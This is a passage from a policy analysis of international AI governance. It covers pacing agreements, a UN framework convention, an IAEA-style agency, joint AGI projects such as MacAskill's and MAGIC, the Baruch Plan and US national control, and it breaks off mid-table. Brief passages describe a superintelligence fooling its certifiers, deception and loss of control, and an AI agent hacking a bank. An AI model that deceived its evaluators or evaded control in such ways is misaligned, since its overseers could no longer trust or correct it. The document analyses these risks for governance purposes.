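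Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose another way to organise the talks until Washington takes the lead. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November about an exemption. Most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance without an exemption seems a reasonable compromise for talks about testing methods or incident reports, but it would probably not be enough for an agreement to delay products, which matters most for pacing.

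Legislation would largely avoid the antitrust problem. A company that waits 90 days because a statute requires it has not conspired with anyone, and neither has Anthropic when it chooses on its own to wait 14 days. The legal risk is greatest when companies make matching promises, each only because the others do. An American waiver would not remove that risk abroad, since the European Union and other jurisdictions enforce their own competition laws.

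### Whether companies should set their own pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry design its own supervision. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and that each of the three steps would benefit the company.

Karpf's best argument is that the evaluators would not be independent of the companies they assess. Bank supervisors have power because the government places them in banks and can impose heavy fines, whereas evaluators whom a company invites depend on its goodwill. Evaluators also need much the same skills as the company's engineers, and Karpf says that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of that, many will eventually apply to work for the company they are assessing, and if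 they earn as much, the money will probably come from people who have invested in the company. He expects them to act more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books, than like a bank regulator. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who complains that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

Amodei's sequel addresses part of this objection by proposing to write evaluators, audits and speed limits into law. He had already asked governments in September to require evaluators at other companies. A law could also pay the evaluators from public funds and bar them for some years from joining companies they had assessed. But the objection still applies to everything Anthropic has done so far, all of which the company could reverse at any time.

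### The lead over China

A slowdown confined to democracies could let others catch up. MIRI estimates that American companies are around six months ahead of the nearest Chinese company. If American companies halved their speed and Chinese companies kept theirs, the lead would last a year. It might last somewhat longer, because Chinese developers learn from American models and so might slow down too. Amodei also hopes that export controls will extend the lead.

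Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. If his doubt is justified, democracies could safely slow down more than Amodei allows.

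Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project starts from the same short lead but reaches a very different conclusion in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He argues that making the risk very small would probably require a deal with China, because it would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead. He complains that Amodei's sequel hardly mentions international coordination. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US was serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race, he would resume research, but only as fast as the US needed to avoid losing.

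Häggström wants AI development to stop completely. He compares it to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei now offers to slow to about 85. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

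Much of this dispute is about how long safety research will take. A modest slowdown within the American lead might be enough if the research takes one or two years, but not if it takes ten. This uncertainty matters less for OpenAI's version, because its limits depend on safeguards rather than dates. Taken literally, that version could become a prohibition, because nobody would be allowed to build a system beyond the first limit until someone showed that people could monitor it, and that might never happen. In practice, this depends on who judges the evidence, and a company that has spent billions of dollars on its next model is a poor judge of whether it should be allowed to train that model.

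### What an international version would need

None of these proposals is yet an international framework. The companies' promises bind no government, and Amodei's law would bind only companies under American jurisdiction. To create one, states would first have to agree on a limit and a common way to measure it. If the limit were on perplexity, a neutral body could test every developer's pretrained model on a collection of texts kept secret so that no company could train on them. The limit would also have to cover reinforcement learning and companies' internal use of new models, or it would miss much of the progress it was meant to slow.

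Each state would then have to pass a law requiring its companies to comply and to admit evaluators they could not choose or dismiss. China would have to accept the same duties as the US, and both governments would need some assurance that the other had no undeclared project. The hotline they are setting up for reporting AI incidents does not provide that assurance.

One practical advantage of a pacing agreement over a prohibition like MIRI's is that it would restrict only the few companies near the frontier. The US and China could start it almost by themselves, and a university in Brazil would be unaffected. Other states would have to join as their own developers approached the limit. They would also be concerned about models just below the limit, because anybody could train such a model further once a company had published it.

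The clause on raising the limit might be the hardest to write. If both the US and China had to consent, the country that was behind could refuse until it caught up. If each government could instead decide for its own companies, the limit would last only until one government felt ready to go on.

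## A UN framework convention and an international AI agency

Supporters of a UN framework convention would start with as many countries as possible, whereas a pacing agreement could start with two. They would leave the disputed limits to later protocols. Many of them also want an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check compliance.

### Goals first, protocols later

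*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Canadian think tank the Centre for International Governance Innovation, proposes a treaty to share the benefits of AI, reduce its global risks, and make decisions about its future in a way that represents everyone. The treaty would create only one body, a Conference of the Parties, where member states would negotiate protocols. Those protocols could set up other institutions later, so that arguments about the institutions would not delay the treaty.

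The design lists nine possible protocols, on subjects including access to AI tools, military uses and sentient AI. Letting each state choose which ones to ratify makes the treaty easy to join, but it also makes it harder for states to trade concessions across protocols. If rich countries could ratify a protocol on safety and ignore one on sharing the income from AI, poorer countries might withhold cooperation on safety until they received the money.

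Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose negotiating the safety protocol early, because the harm could be catastrophic and might come within a few years. Each party would promise not to allow any AI system that posed an unacceptable risk to global public safety, and to cooperate with inspections. The rules would depend on how risky a system was.

| Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Each state decides for itself |
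| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards |
| Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may build and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may build the system until adequate safety and control methods exist |

A political council would set the boundaries between these tiers and decide on enforcement. A scientific commission would estimate the risk of each kind of system, an agency would write the licensing standards and monitor compliance, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. The joint laboratory would be a fifth body.

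Unlike many UN documents on AI, the protocol would cover superintelligence by name. Its drafters include the accidental or deliberate creation of an uncontrolled superintelligence among the risks it should prevent, so such a system would belong in the bottom row of the table. The protocol could therefore become a prohibition like MIRI's if methods of control lagged behind, or light licensing if they kept up, so governments that disagree about the danger could all sign it.

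They would then have the same disagreement in the council. The drafters mention one possible reference point, the standard for nuclear plants, where the yearly chance of severe core damage typically has to stay below one in 10,000. That standard would be too loose for a global catastrophe. If ten developers each had a one in 10,000 chance of causing one every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe within 50 years would be about 5%.

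When scientists disagreed, the council would act on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. If those estimates put a new model's risk anywhere from one in a million to one in ten, the council would treat it as one in ten and presumably forbid the model. A government that wanted the model could change that result by persuading the council that the highest estimates were unreasonable.

Some framework conventions never get the protocols they need, and others get them late. States adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, but its first protocol with binding emissions cuts, agreed in Kyoto, did not take effect until 2005, and the US never ratified it. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) recommends a hybrid, a broad convention that already contains specific duties on the points where states agree. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention works this way. It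 covers subjects from taxes to smuggling, and also requires health warnings to fill at least 30% of the main sides of a cigarette packet. An AI convention could include from the start a duty to report serious incidents.

### What an AI agency could borrow from the IAEA

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, every member without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Each of these states declares its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, compare what they find with the state's records, and install seals and cameras. They aim to detect when enough material for a bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium, goes missing, and to do so within about a month if the material is ready to use.

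After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while its declared facilities passed inspection. The IAEA responded in 1997 with an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places in countries that accept it. If the agency's board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. The IAEA can withdraw technical help, but only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every country.

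Several of these functions would suit AI. States could declare large computing clusters and training runs, and inspectors could check the declarations, although the methods for checking them are immature. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose that the agency accredit national regulators and issue licences itself in countries that have no regulator. The IAEA also helps its members use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation, which gives them a reason to accept inspections. An AI agency could similarly offer computing power and help with testing.

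The most serious weakness in the analogy is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967, including the US and China, from mandatory inspections. They accept IAEA inspections only at facilities they choose to offer. An AI agency with the same exemptions could require inspections in most countries, but not in those most likely to build a superintelligence.

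Inspectors would also lack an equivalent of the 8 kg threshold, because neither training compute nor perplexity measures danger directly. They would have less time to respond to a theft, since a stolen AI model can be run the same day, whereas someone who steals plutonium still has to build a bomb, so discovery within a month may be soon enough. And because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, inspectors would find nothing missing.

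The IAEA already inspects nuclear plants that belong to companies, so private ownership of AI is less of an obstacle to inspection than people often suppose. But an AI company may change its models every few weeks, while a reactor stays much the same for decades, so the agency would probably need evaluators embedded in the companies more than visiting inspectors.

### The 2025 report on AGI

In 2024 the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA) asked a group of experts how the assembly should deal with AGI. The Council consists of former presidents of the assembly and can't make decisions for the UN. Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project chaired the nine-member panel, which included Stuart Russell, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Lan Xue from China. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025)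 announced the release of the panel's report on 28 May 2025 and its submission to the assembly's president.

The panel thought AGI could arrive before 2030 and that governance systems would take years to set up. It wanted the General Assembly to hold a session on AGI and consider four measures, according to the Spanish edition of its report, UNCPGA's *Gobernanza de la Transición hacia la Inteligencia Artificial General (IAG)* (2025). A global observatory would track research and give governments early warning. An international system would certify AGI as secure and trustworthy, including by verifying that it did not deceive people. A framework convention would set tiers of risk, with licences for some systems, joint research centres for the riskiest ones, and red lines for developers. The UN would also study whether to create an AGI agency. The panel mentioned the IAEA as a possible model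 but warned that governing AGI would be far more complex than governing nuclear energy.

None of the four measures deals with superintelligence. In its instructions to the panel, which are included in an appendix, the Council notes that AGI might eventually evolve into a superintelligence beyond human control. The red lines could in principle stop developers before that point, but the panel did not say where to draw them. Certification might be even harder to apply to a superintelligence than to AGI, because a system far more capable than its examiners could probably work out what they wanted to see.

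The recommendations had made little progress a year later. In his May slides for the Council, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Glenn (2026) was still proposing that member states request the special session. He also suggested that a "Committee of the Willing" carry out the agency study, and noted that the Future of Life Institute was drafting a treaty on AI and AGI under José Jaime Villalobos, a member of the 2025 panel.

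### What the UN already has

The UN General Assembly has created two bodies for AI, but neither can make rules. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes the August 2025 resolution that established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects each year, and governments discuss it at the Dialogue. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, so they have no mandate to discuss an arms race.

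Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, covered seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and the management of AI, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026). The panel had warned in June, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, that AI could do catastrophic harm "on its own" as well as in the hands of malicious users, and that it was advancing faster than scientists could understand it or governments could adjust. In November the panel published a brief on AI in poorer countries. AI models perform far worse in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, and can be less safe in them.

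Superintelligence has not been a priority for the panel. Glenn quotes Bengio as saying that the panel had no working group on AGI, and that most members worried more about present harms, inequality and the concentration of power. Some industry-affiliated members and academics also resisted anything they thought hypothetical. Bengio expected the panel to mention deception by AI but not the loss of control that might follow. The June warning about AI causing catastrophic harm "on its own" suggests the panel went somewhat further than he expected.

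The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. It was meant to discuss how to set rules, and GDN Online reported that it was not supposed to produce a treaty. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed a more ambitious multi-year programme, including a global framework for evaluating frontier models. The next Dialogue is due in New York in 2027. UN members committed to creating both bodies in the 2024 Global Digital Compact, which comes up for review in the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

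### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on governments to "develop within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country could put these into practice (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)).

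The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI systems and common ways to verify risks, and that the companies must be accountable. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in the same speech he again urged negotiations on a legally binding agreement about autonomous weapons. He described the wider AI framework only as "principles-based", so governments could satisfy his request with a voluntary document.

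It is also unclear how much Guterres expected within the year. Elsewhere in his Bridgetown remarks, quoted by allAfrica, he asked governments only to "begin discussions". A set of principles seems achievable by November 2027, particularly with the review of the Digital Compact starting that autumn, but a treaty with inspectors does not. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push.

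None of the items on his list concerns superintelligence specifically. But he said in Bridgetown that AI models must not evolve faster than people's capacity to control their safety, which is close to the principle behind OpenAI's proposed limits. A government could cite that statement to argue for limiting the pace of AI development.

### Slowness, the veto and enforcement

The most common objection to the UN route is that it is too slow. Even the Council of Europe, a much smaller organisation, needed about two years to negotiate its framework convention on AI, starting in spring 2022 (GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026)). Suppose UN talks began in January 2027 and also took two years. If a safety protocol then followed and took effect as quickly as the Montreal Protocol did after the Vienna Convention, it would bind its members from autumn 2032.

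Negotiating the first protocol together with the convention, as Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose, would bring that forward to spring 2030. They also propose letting a core group of countries adopt the protocol before the rest. This would help, but the estimate assumes that governments want an agreement about as much as they wanted to protect the ozone layer. An AFP report in The Express Tribune calls international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the US and China compete for the lead.

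Governments have moved much faster after a disaster. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and a convention requiring states to notify others of nuclear accidents was in force six months later. The IAEA already existed and could host the talks, and it had published guidelines on the subject the year before. This is a good argument for setting up an AI agency early, even a weak one, although governments that wait for an accident before acting on superintelligence may act too late.

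The five permanent members of the Security Council cannot use their veto in the General Assembly, so it need not stop countries from writing a treaty. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons at a UN conference that the nuclear powers boycotted. But none of the nuclear powers has joined, and they have kept their weapons. A superintelligence treaty that the US and China ignored would probably have just as little effect.

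The veto would do the most damage to enforcement. If an AI agency reported violations to the Security Council, as the IAEA does, the US and China could each block any action against themselves or against countries they wanted to protect. In 2024, for example, Russia used its veto to end the work of the experts who monitored UN sanctions on North Korea.

A convention could avoid the Security Council by letting its own members impose penalties. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with non-members, and no permanent member of the Council can veto that. Members of an AI convention could likewise refuse to sell chips to violators or buy their AI services. President Macron of France suggested something similar in Bridgetown when he said that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a voluntary declaration, to gain access to markets. Such penalties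 would hurt a company that earned much of its income abroad, but they would hardly deter a government that expected superintelligence to make its country the most powerful in the world. Against such a government, an agency would mainly help by giving early warning.

### Why include countries that cannot build superintelligence?

In 2024 the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence looked at seven leading AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118 countries, about 61% of the UN's members and mostly in the Global South, belonged to none. According to allAfrica, Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI before.

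One reason to include countries that do not lead in AI is fairness, since an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger people in Barbados as much as people in California. Another is that if a treaty covered only today's leading countries, a developer could move its data centres to a country outside it. Testers in the other countries can also find failures that American or Chinese testers miss, especially in languages the developers do not speak.

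Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in Bridgetown that her government should be able to cut off access to an AI company's models in an emergency, and that this ability should be a condition of buying them. She also agreed that an AI laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. A small country could hardly win such terms from a large company by itself, but it might if a hundred countries adopted the same standard.

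Universal membership could also make superintelligence a lower priority. Many governments care more about getting access to AI than about restricting it, and participants in Bridgetown asked for shared regional pools of computing power and more investment in the Global South. These requests are compatible with safety rules, and granting them could help win agreement to those rules, as technical help does in the IAEA's case. But diplomats have limited time, and the scientific panel's priorities suggest that a large UN body may spend most of it on present problems.

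Splitting the work between a universal convention and a safety protocol for a core group would ease this difficulty. The countries with frontier developers could agree on strict rules while the others negotiated about access and money. Unless the core group gave countries without AI companies seats on the council, though, a country like Barbados might be able to vote on how to share computing power but not on whether anyone may build a superintelligence.

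## A joint international project to build advanced AI

Some researchers want states to build AGI together in a single project, which would also decide whether to go on to superintelligence. An agency modelled on the IAEA would inspect AI developers but not build AI itself, whereas in a joint project the governments that made the rules would also own the systems. They could slow down when they saw a danger without fearing that a competitor would overtake them. This works only if the project has no serious competitor, so its supporters also want limits on what others may build.

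### Forethought's plan

One unusually detailed proposal is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether the project had built AGI.

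Nine countries would found the project. The US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share sensitive information, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of chips. Other countries and very large companies could buy shares. MacAskill would encourage China to join but assumes that the US would not accept it as a founder. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

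Members would forbid anyone on their territory to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP unless the project approved. The project could lower this limit as training methods improved. Anyone it approved would have to accept oversight to ensure that the model could not do much to automate AI research. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner. MacAskill accepts that because a large lead would let the project pause at dangerous moments, and he thinks a pause of even a few months could be very valuable.

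The US would hold 52% of the shares and the eight other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that had not trained models above the limit without permission or attacked a member. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among these countries and half by population. If the project made $1 trillion a year in profit and 190 countries qualified, Barbados would receive over $900 per inhabitant from this 10% and India about $6. Countries in good standing could also buy access to the project's models, and members would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other countries would lose all trade related to AI.

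The remaining 23% of the shares would be for sale. Votes would follow shares, except that companies and individuals would have none.

Half of the project's computing power would be in the US and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries would have kill switches for the data centres, to stop the US from seizing everything once AGI existed. The project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to cooperate to decrypt one. MacAskill concedes that the US might refuse the kill switches. He mentions a milder version in which each founder could destroy only its own chips, but that would leave the American chips running. Dividing a model also protects it better in storage than in use, because running a model generally requires decrypting it.

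### What Intelsat shows about votes

MacAskill took much of this design from Intelsat, which the US and its allies set up in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how members invested capital and received satellite service, technical information and a return on their money. Votes were based on each member's use of the system, which negotiators first estimated from international telephone traffic. The US started with about 60% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%, so the US also needed some European votes.

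Governments signed the agreement two years after Congress passed a law to create such a system, much faster than the arms and ozone treaties. The US managed this partly by negotiating with a small group of allies outside the UN, and partly by promising to renegotiate. New terms that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%.

MacAskill's draft treaty includes a similar promise, with final terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But American officials in 1964 expected their lead in satellites to shrink anyway, so they gave up little by promising. Forethought acknowledges that the US may be less willing to do the same if its lead in AI is growing.

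Intelsat could also tolerate outsiders. The Soviet Union launched a rival satellite system in 1971, which stayed small and endangered nobody. A rival AI project might be far more dangerous, even if it stayed small.

### Who could stop the project from going beyond AGI

Suppose the project has built AGI and the US wants it to train a superintelligence. The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for "major decisions", such as which company to hire, what limits to place on an AI's values, and when to deploy a model. Training a more powerful model is not on the list. The US could therefore approve the training with its 52% of the votes, even if every other member objected.

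The other members would have one way to prevent this. The project's policy on when it is safe to develop more powerful models needs two-thirds of the votes, so these members could insist that it treat developing superintelligence as a major decision. The table shows who could then block that decision, assuming that countries hold all the shares and the eight smaller founders hold equal amounts.

| Opponents | Share of votes | Can they block if a simple majority decides? | If two-thirds of votes are needed? | If two-thirds of founders must also agree? |
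|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US | 52% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All eight other founders | 15% | No | No | Yes |
| Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea | 7.5% | No | No | Yes |
| Every country except the nine founders | 33% | No | No | No |
| Those countries and one of the smaller founders | 35% | No | Yes | Yes |

The founders together have 67% of the votes, just enough to overrule the rest of the world. The rule in the last column matters most to American allies, because it would let any four founders stop the project. MacAskill's outline includes this rule, but the draft treaty omits it.

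Selling shares to companies could weaken the other countries further. If companies bought the full 23% on sale, only 77% of the shares would carry votes, and the US would have 67.5% of the votes, enough to make major decisions alone under the two-thirds rule. The same would be true at the start, before any of these shares were sold. The draft could avoid this by requiring two-thirds of all shares instead of two-thirds of the votes, but its wording is unclear.

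### The alternatives, and MacAskill's doubts

MacAskill compares his plan with three others. A project run by the US alone would probably make decisions faster and might keep secrets more easily, but no ally could restrain a president who wanted to use AGI to become a dictator. Regulated private companies would innovate more and spread power more widely, but they would keep racing each other and might protect their models from theft less well. A UN project would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China, but he thinks it would be less feasible, more likely to stall in the Security Council, and likely to require larger concessions to authoritarian governments.

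He tentatively prefers the international project but calls his note work in progress and says many of its details are surely wrong. He worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions, the concentration of power, and how unusual such an arrangement would be. He has grown more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal, and now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software would have a fairly modest effect and that companies would solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly. He is working out the details now mainly because politicians might suddenly want such a project after some shock and set one up in a hurry.

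### A consortium for everyone

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a project that all countries could join and that alone could legally develop advanced AI. Members would ban all other training runs above a suggested limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of MacAskill's figure. Cloud companies would enforce the ban at first, and members would later control the supply of chips as well. *Taking control* (2023) pairs the same consortium with a global cap on computing power, so that the consortium's researchers could study how to control powerful AI without having to race anyone.

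Unlike MacAskill's project, which would start by pulling far ahead, the consortium would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to redesign them so that people could understand and limit what they did. It would build more capable models only after proving the new design safe, and would otherwise stop and wait. The first benefits for members would probably be scientific, such as new medical treatments.

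Hausenloy and colleagues admit several weaknesses. A single laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many competing groups, and a method that made small models safer and more efficient could make large ones more dangerous if it leaked. For security, the consortium would also have to restrict who worked on the most advanced systems, so many members would obey the ban without taking part in the research. The paper does not discuss whether governments would ever agree to this, a large omission because the consortium depends on nearly universal membership. The US once proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear technology.

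### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 a US government committee asked a group of experts, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how to control atomic energy. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which they finished by March, concluded that inspections would not be enough. It proposed an international authority that would own all uranium and other raw materials for bombs and carry out every dangerous activity itself. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would end up with all of them if the system collapsed.

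Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the US on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a revised version on 14 June. His speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), contains an argument that also applies to AI. If only the authority may do dangerous work, inspectors who see anyone else doing it know at once that something is wrong, without having to guess what the work is for. The authority would also have to lead the world in nuclear research, because otherwise it might not recognise misuse.

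Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators, with no country able to veto it. The US would not stop making bombs or give up its existing ones until the system of control was working. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the plan required a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. The Soviet Union would have revealed secrets while the US gave up almost nothing, and the US could have abandoned the process partway without losing much. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

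Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and would discuss how to check compliance only after the ban was in force. According to OSTI's *international control*, he also refused to give up the veto and later rejected Baruch's proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". In December the commission voted ten to none to approve a report that included Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so the council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

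Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several problems would have made the plan fail. The two governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. By mid-1946 American officials had given up hope of an agreement and were negotiating for propaganda. The Soviets were negotiating for propaganda too, and also hoped to learn about the American bomb.

An AI project could face the same dispute about who goes first. If China joined MacAskill's project, it would have to stop its largest training runs while a project under American control continued. China might well demand that the US stop too, much as Gromyko did. Zaidi and Dafoe note that today's great powers have less incompatible interests than the US and the Soviet Union did in 1946. But AI is harder to verify, private companies develop most of it, and no AI disaster has yet shocked people as Hiroshima did. Zaidi and Dafoe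 also warn against drawing firm conclusions from one case.

The blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (Signore Galilei, 2026) suggests that partial controls may be far more feasible than a monopoly. The founding of the IAEA eleven years after Baruch's speech supports that view. Still, the episode gives some support to preparing early. Less than a year after Hiroshima, the US officially proposed to give up its most powerful weapon, using a plan that experts had designed in a few months. MacAskill is preparing for a similar moment with AI.

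### A world government by accident

A project that owned the first superintelligence might no longer need anyone's consent, according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). The project's board would decide which goals and rules its AGI followed. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the project might be able to disarm other countries, stop them from building their own systems and automate nearly the whole economy. The board would then in effect govern the world. Forethought considers this only one possibility, and it becomes less likely if progress is slow or the project depends on outside suppliers.

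Pooling the efforts of many countries reduces this danger in one way, because members can restrain each other and no single president controls the system. But it also makes the project harder for outsiders to restrain. If the US ran the project alone, other countries could threaten war or refuse to supply chip-making equipment. A coalition that included the chip makers would be stronger and have fewer potential opponents.

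As safeguards, Forethought suggests that a coalition of democracies run the project under temporary terms, with each country's votes fixed in advance. If votes depended on population, a country could seize power after AGI by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Forethought also suggests giving countries outside the project large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, partly to give them less reason to steal the project's models or attack its data centres.

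The case for limiting control to democracies is weaker. Forethought argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people increases representation by eight orders of magnitude, while extending it from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only one more. That may be a fair way to count how many moral views have influence, but it is little evidence that a government will respect people who cannot vote for it. Most of the world's population would have no vote and no way to enforce the promises made to them. Because the US would have a majority of the votes, the other members could do little about most decisions if American democracy failed.

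### Keeping the option to stop

Even a project with fair votes could build an AI it could not control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends ways to prevent this in a project run by the US government, without taking a position on whether such a project is a good idea. It does not cover the concentration of power, except to advise the project to plan for an attempted coup by its own staff. Most of its recommendations would also suit an international project.

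Most importantly, the project should be able to give up the goal of building AGI quickly if it finds that it cannot do so safely. Any member of the technical staff could immediately halt a training run through a colleague on duty who had no contact with the model and so could not be influenced by it. More senior people would have to approve longer pauses. The project would also have to stop at fixed points, including before training, before using a new model internally and before giving it more access. To continue, the technical teams would have to present evidence that the next step was safe, and a supermajority of a board of technical experts would have to agree.

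Under MacAskill's draft, the US alone could order the next training run, whereas a minority on Hastings-Woodhouse's board could stop it. She thinks the project would probably have to pause at some point, because nobody yet knows how to show that a much more powerful model is safe.

The project would also need a limit on how much AI could speed up its research. If AI made the work 30 times faster, people might have to spend 30 times as many hours checking it. A separate group should estimate how close other countries are to AGI, since engineers who want to go faster have a reason to exaggerate the threat. Several scientists who built the first atomic bomb later concluded that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had led them to take too many risks.

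If the American project had to stop because of a serious danger, Hastings-Woodhouse says the US should tell China, show it evidence of the danger if possible, and begin talks on a treaty to prevent the spread of such systems. An international project without China would be in the same position, and its members would need a way to check that China had stopped too.

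## National control and deterrence instead of a treaty

A joint project would require governments to share their most valuable technology. Some people expect the leading states to refuse this and every other form of global regulation. They suggest relying instead on national control, in which each government supervises the AI companies on its own territory, or on deterrence, in which rival governments use threats to restrain each other.

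### The American refusal

President Trump argued for national control at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, in the speech in which he renamed AI. He said the US rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he promised to watch AI through the Department of Justice and refused to stifle something he expected to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Less than an hour earlier, Guterres had called for "responsible pacing". In *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, Borenstein (2026) reports that Trump dismissed people who fear that AI will kill everyone by likening them to people who had predicted a climate catastrophe. This argument is weak because a wrong forecast about one danger is not evidence about another.

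National control has better arguments in its favour. Most frontier developers are American, so one government already has legal power over most of the companies that might build a superintelligence. It can control them without first verifying what China is doing, and it can replace a bad rule much faster than a hundred states can amend a treaty. National control also avoids creating a world body that nobody can vote out, which is the danger Forethought sees in a joint project. It can also be quick. Six companies signed a safety accord less than three weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown, and their first deadlines fall 93 days after the signing. The Montreal Protocol, the fastest of the three treaties compared earlier, took six years.

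### Four layers of self-policing

Trump and the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Each company promised four layers of controls and audits. The wording is in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December with a federal task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The dates in the table come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

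| Layer | What each company promised | First deadlines |
|---|---|---|
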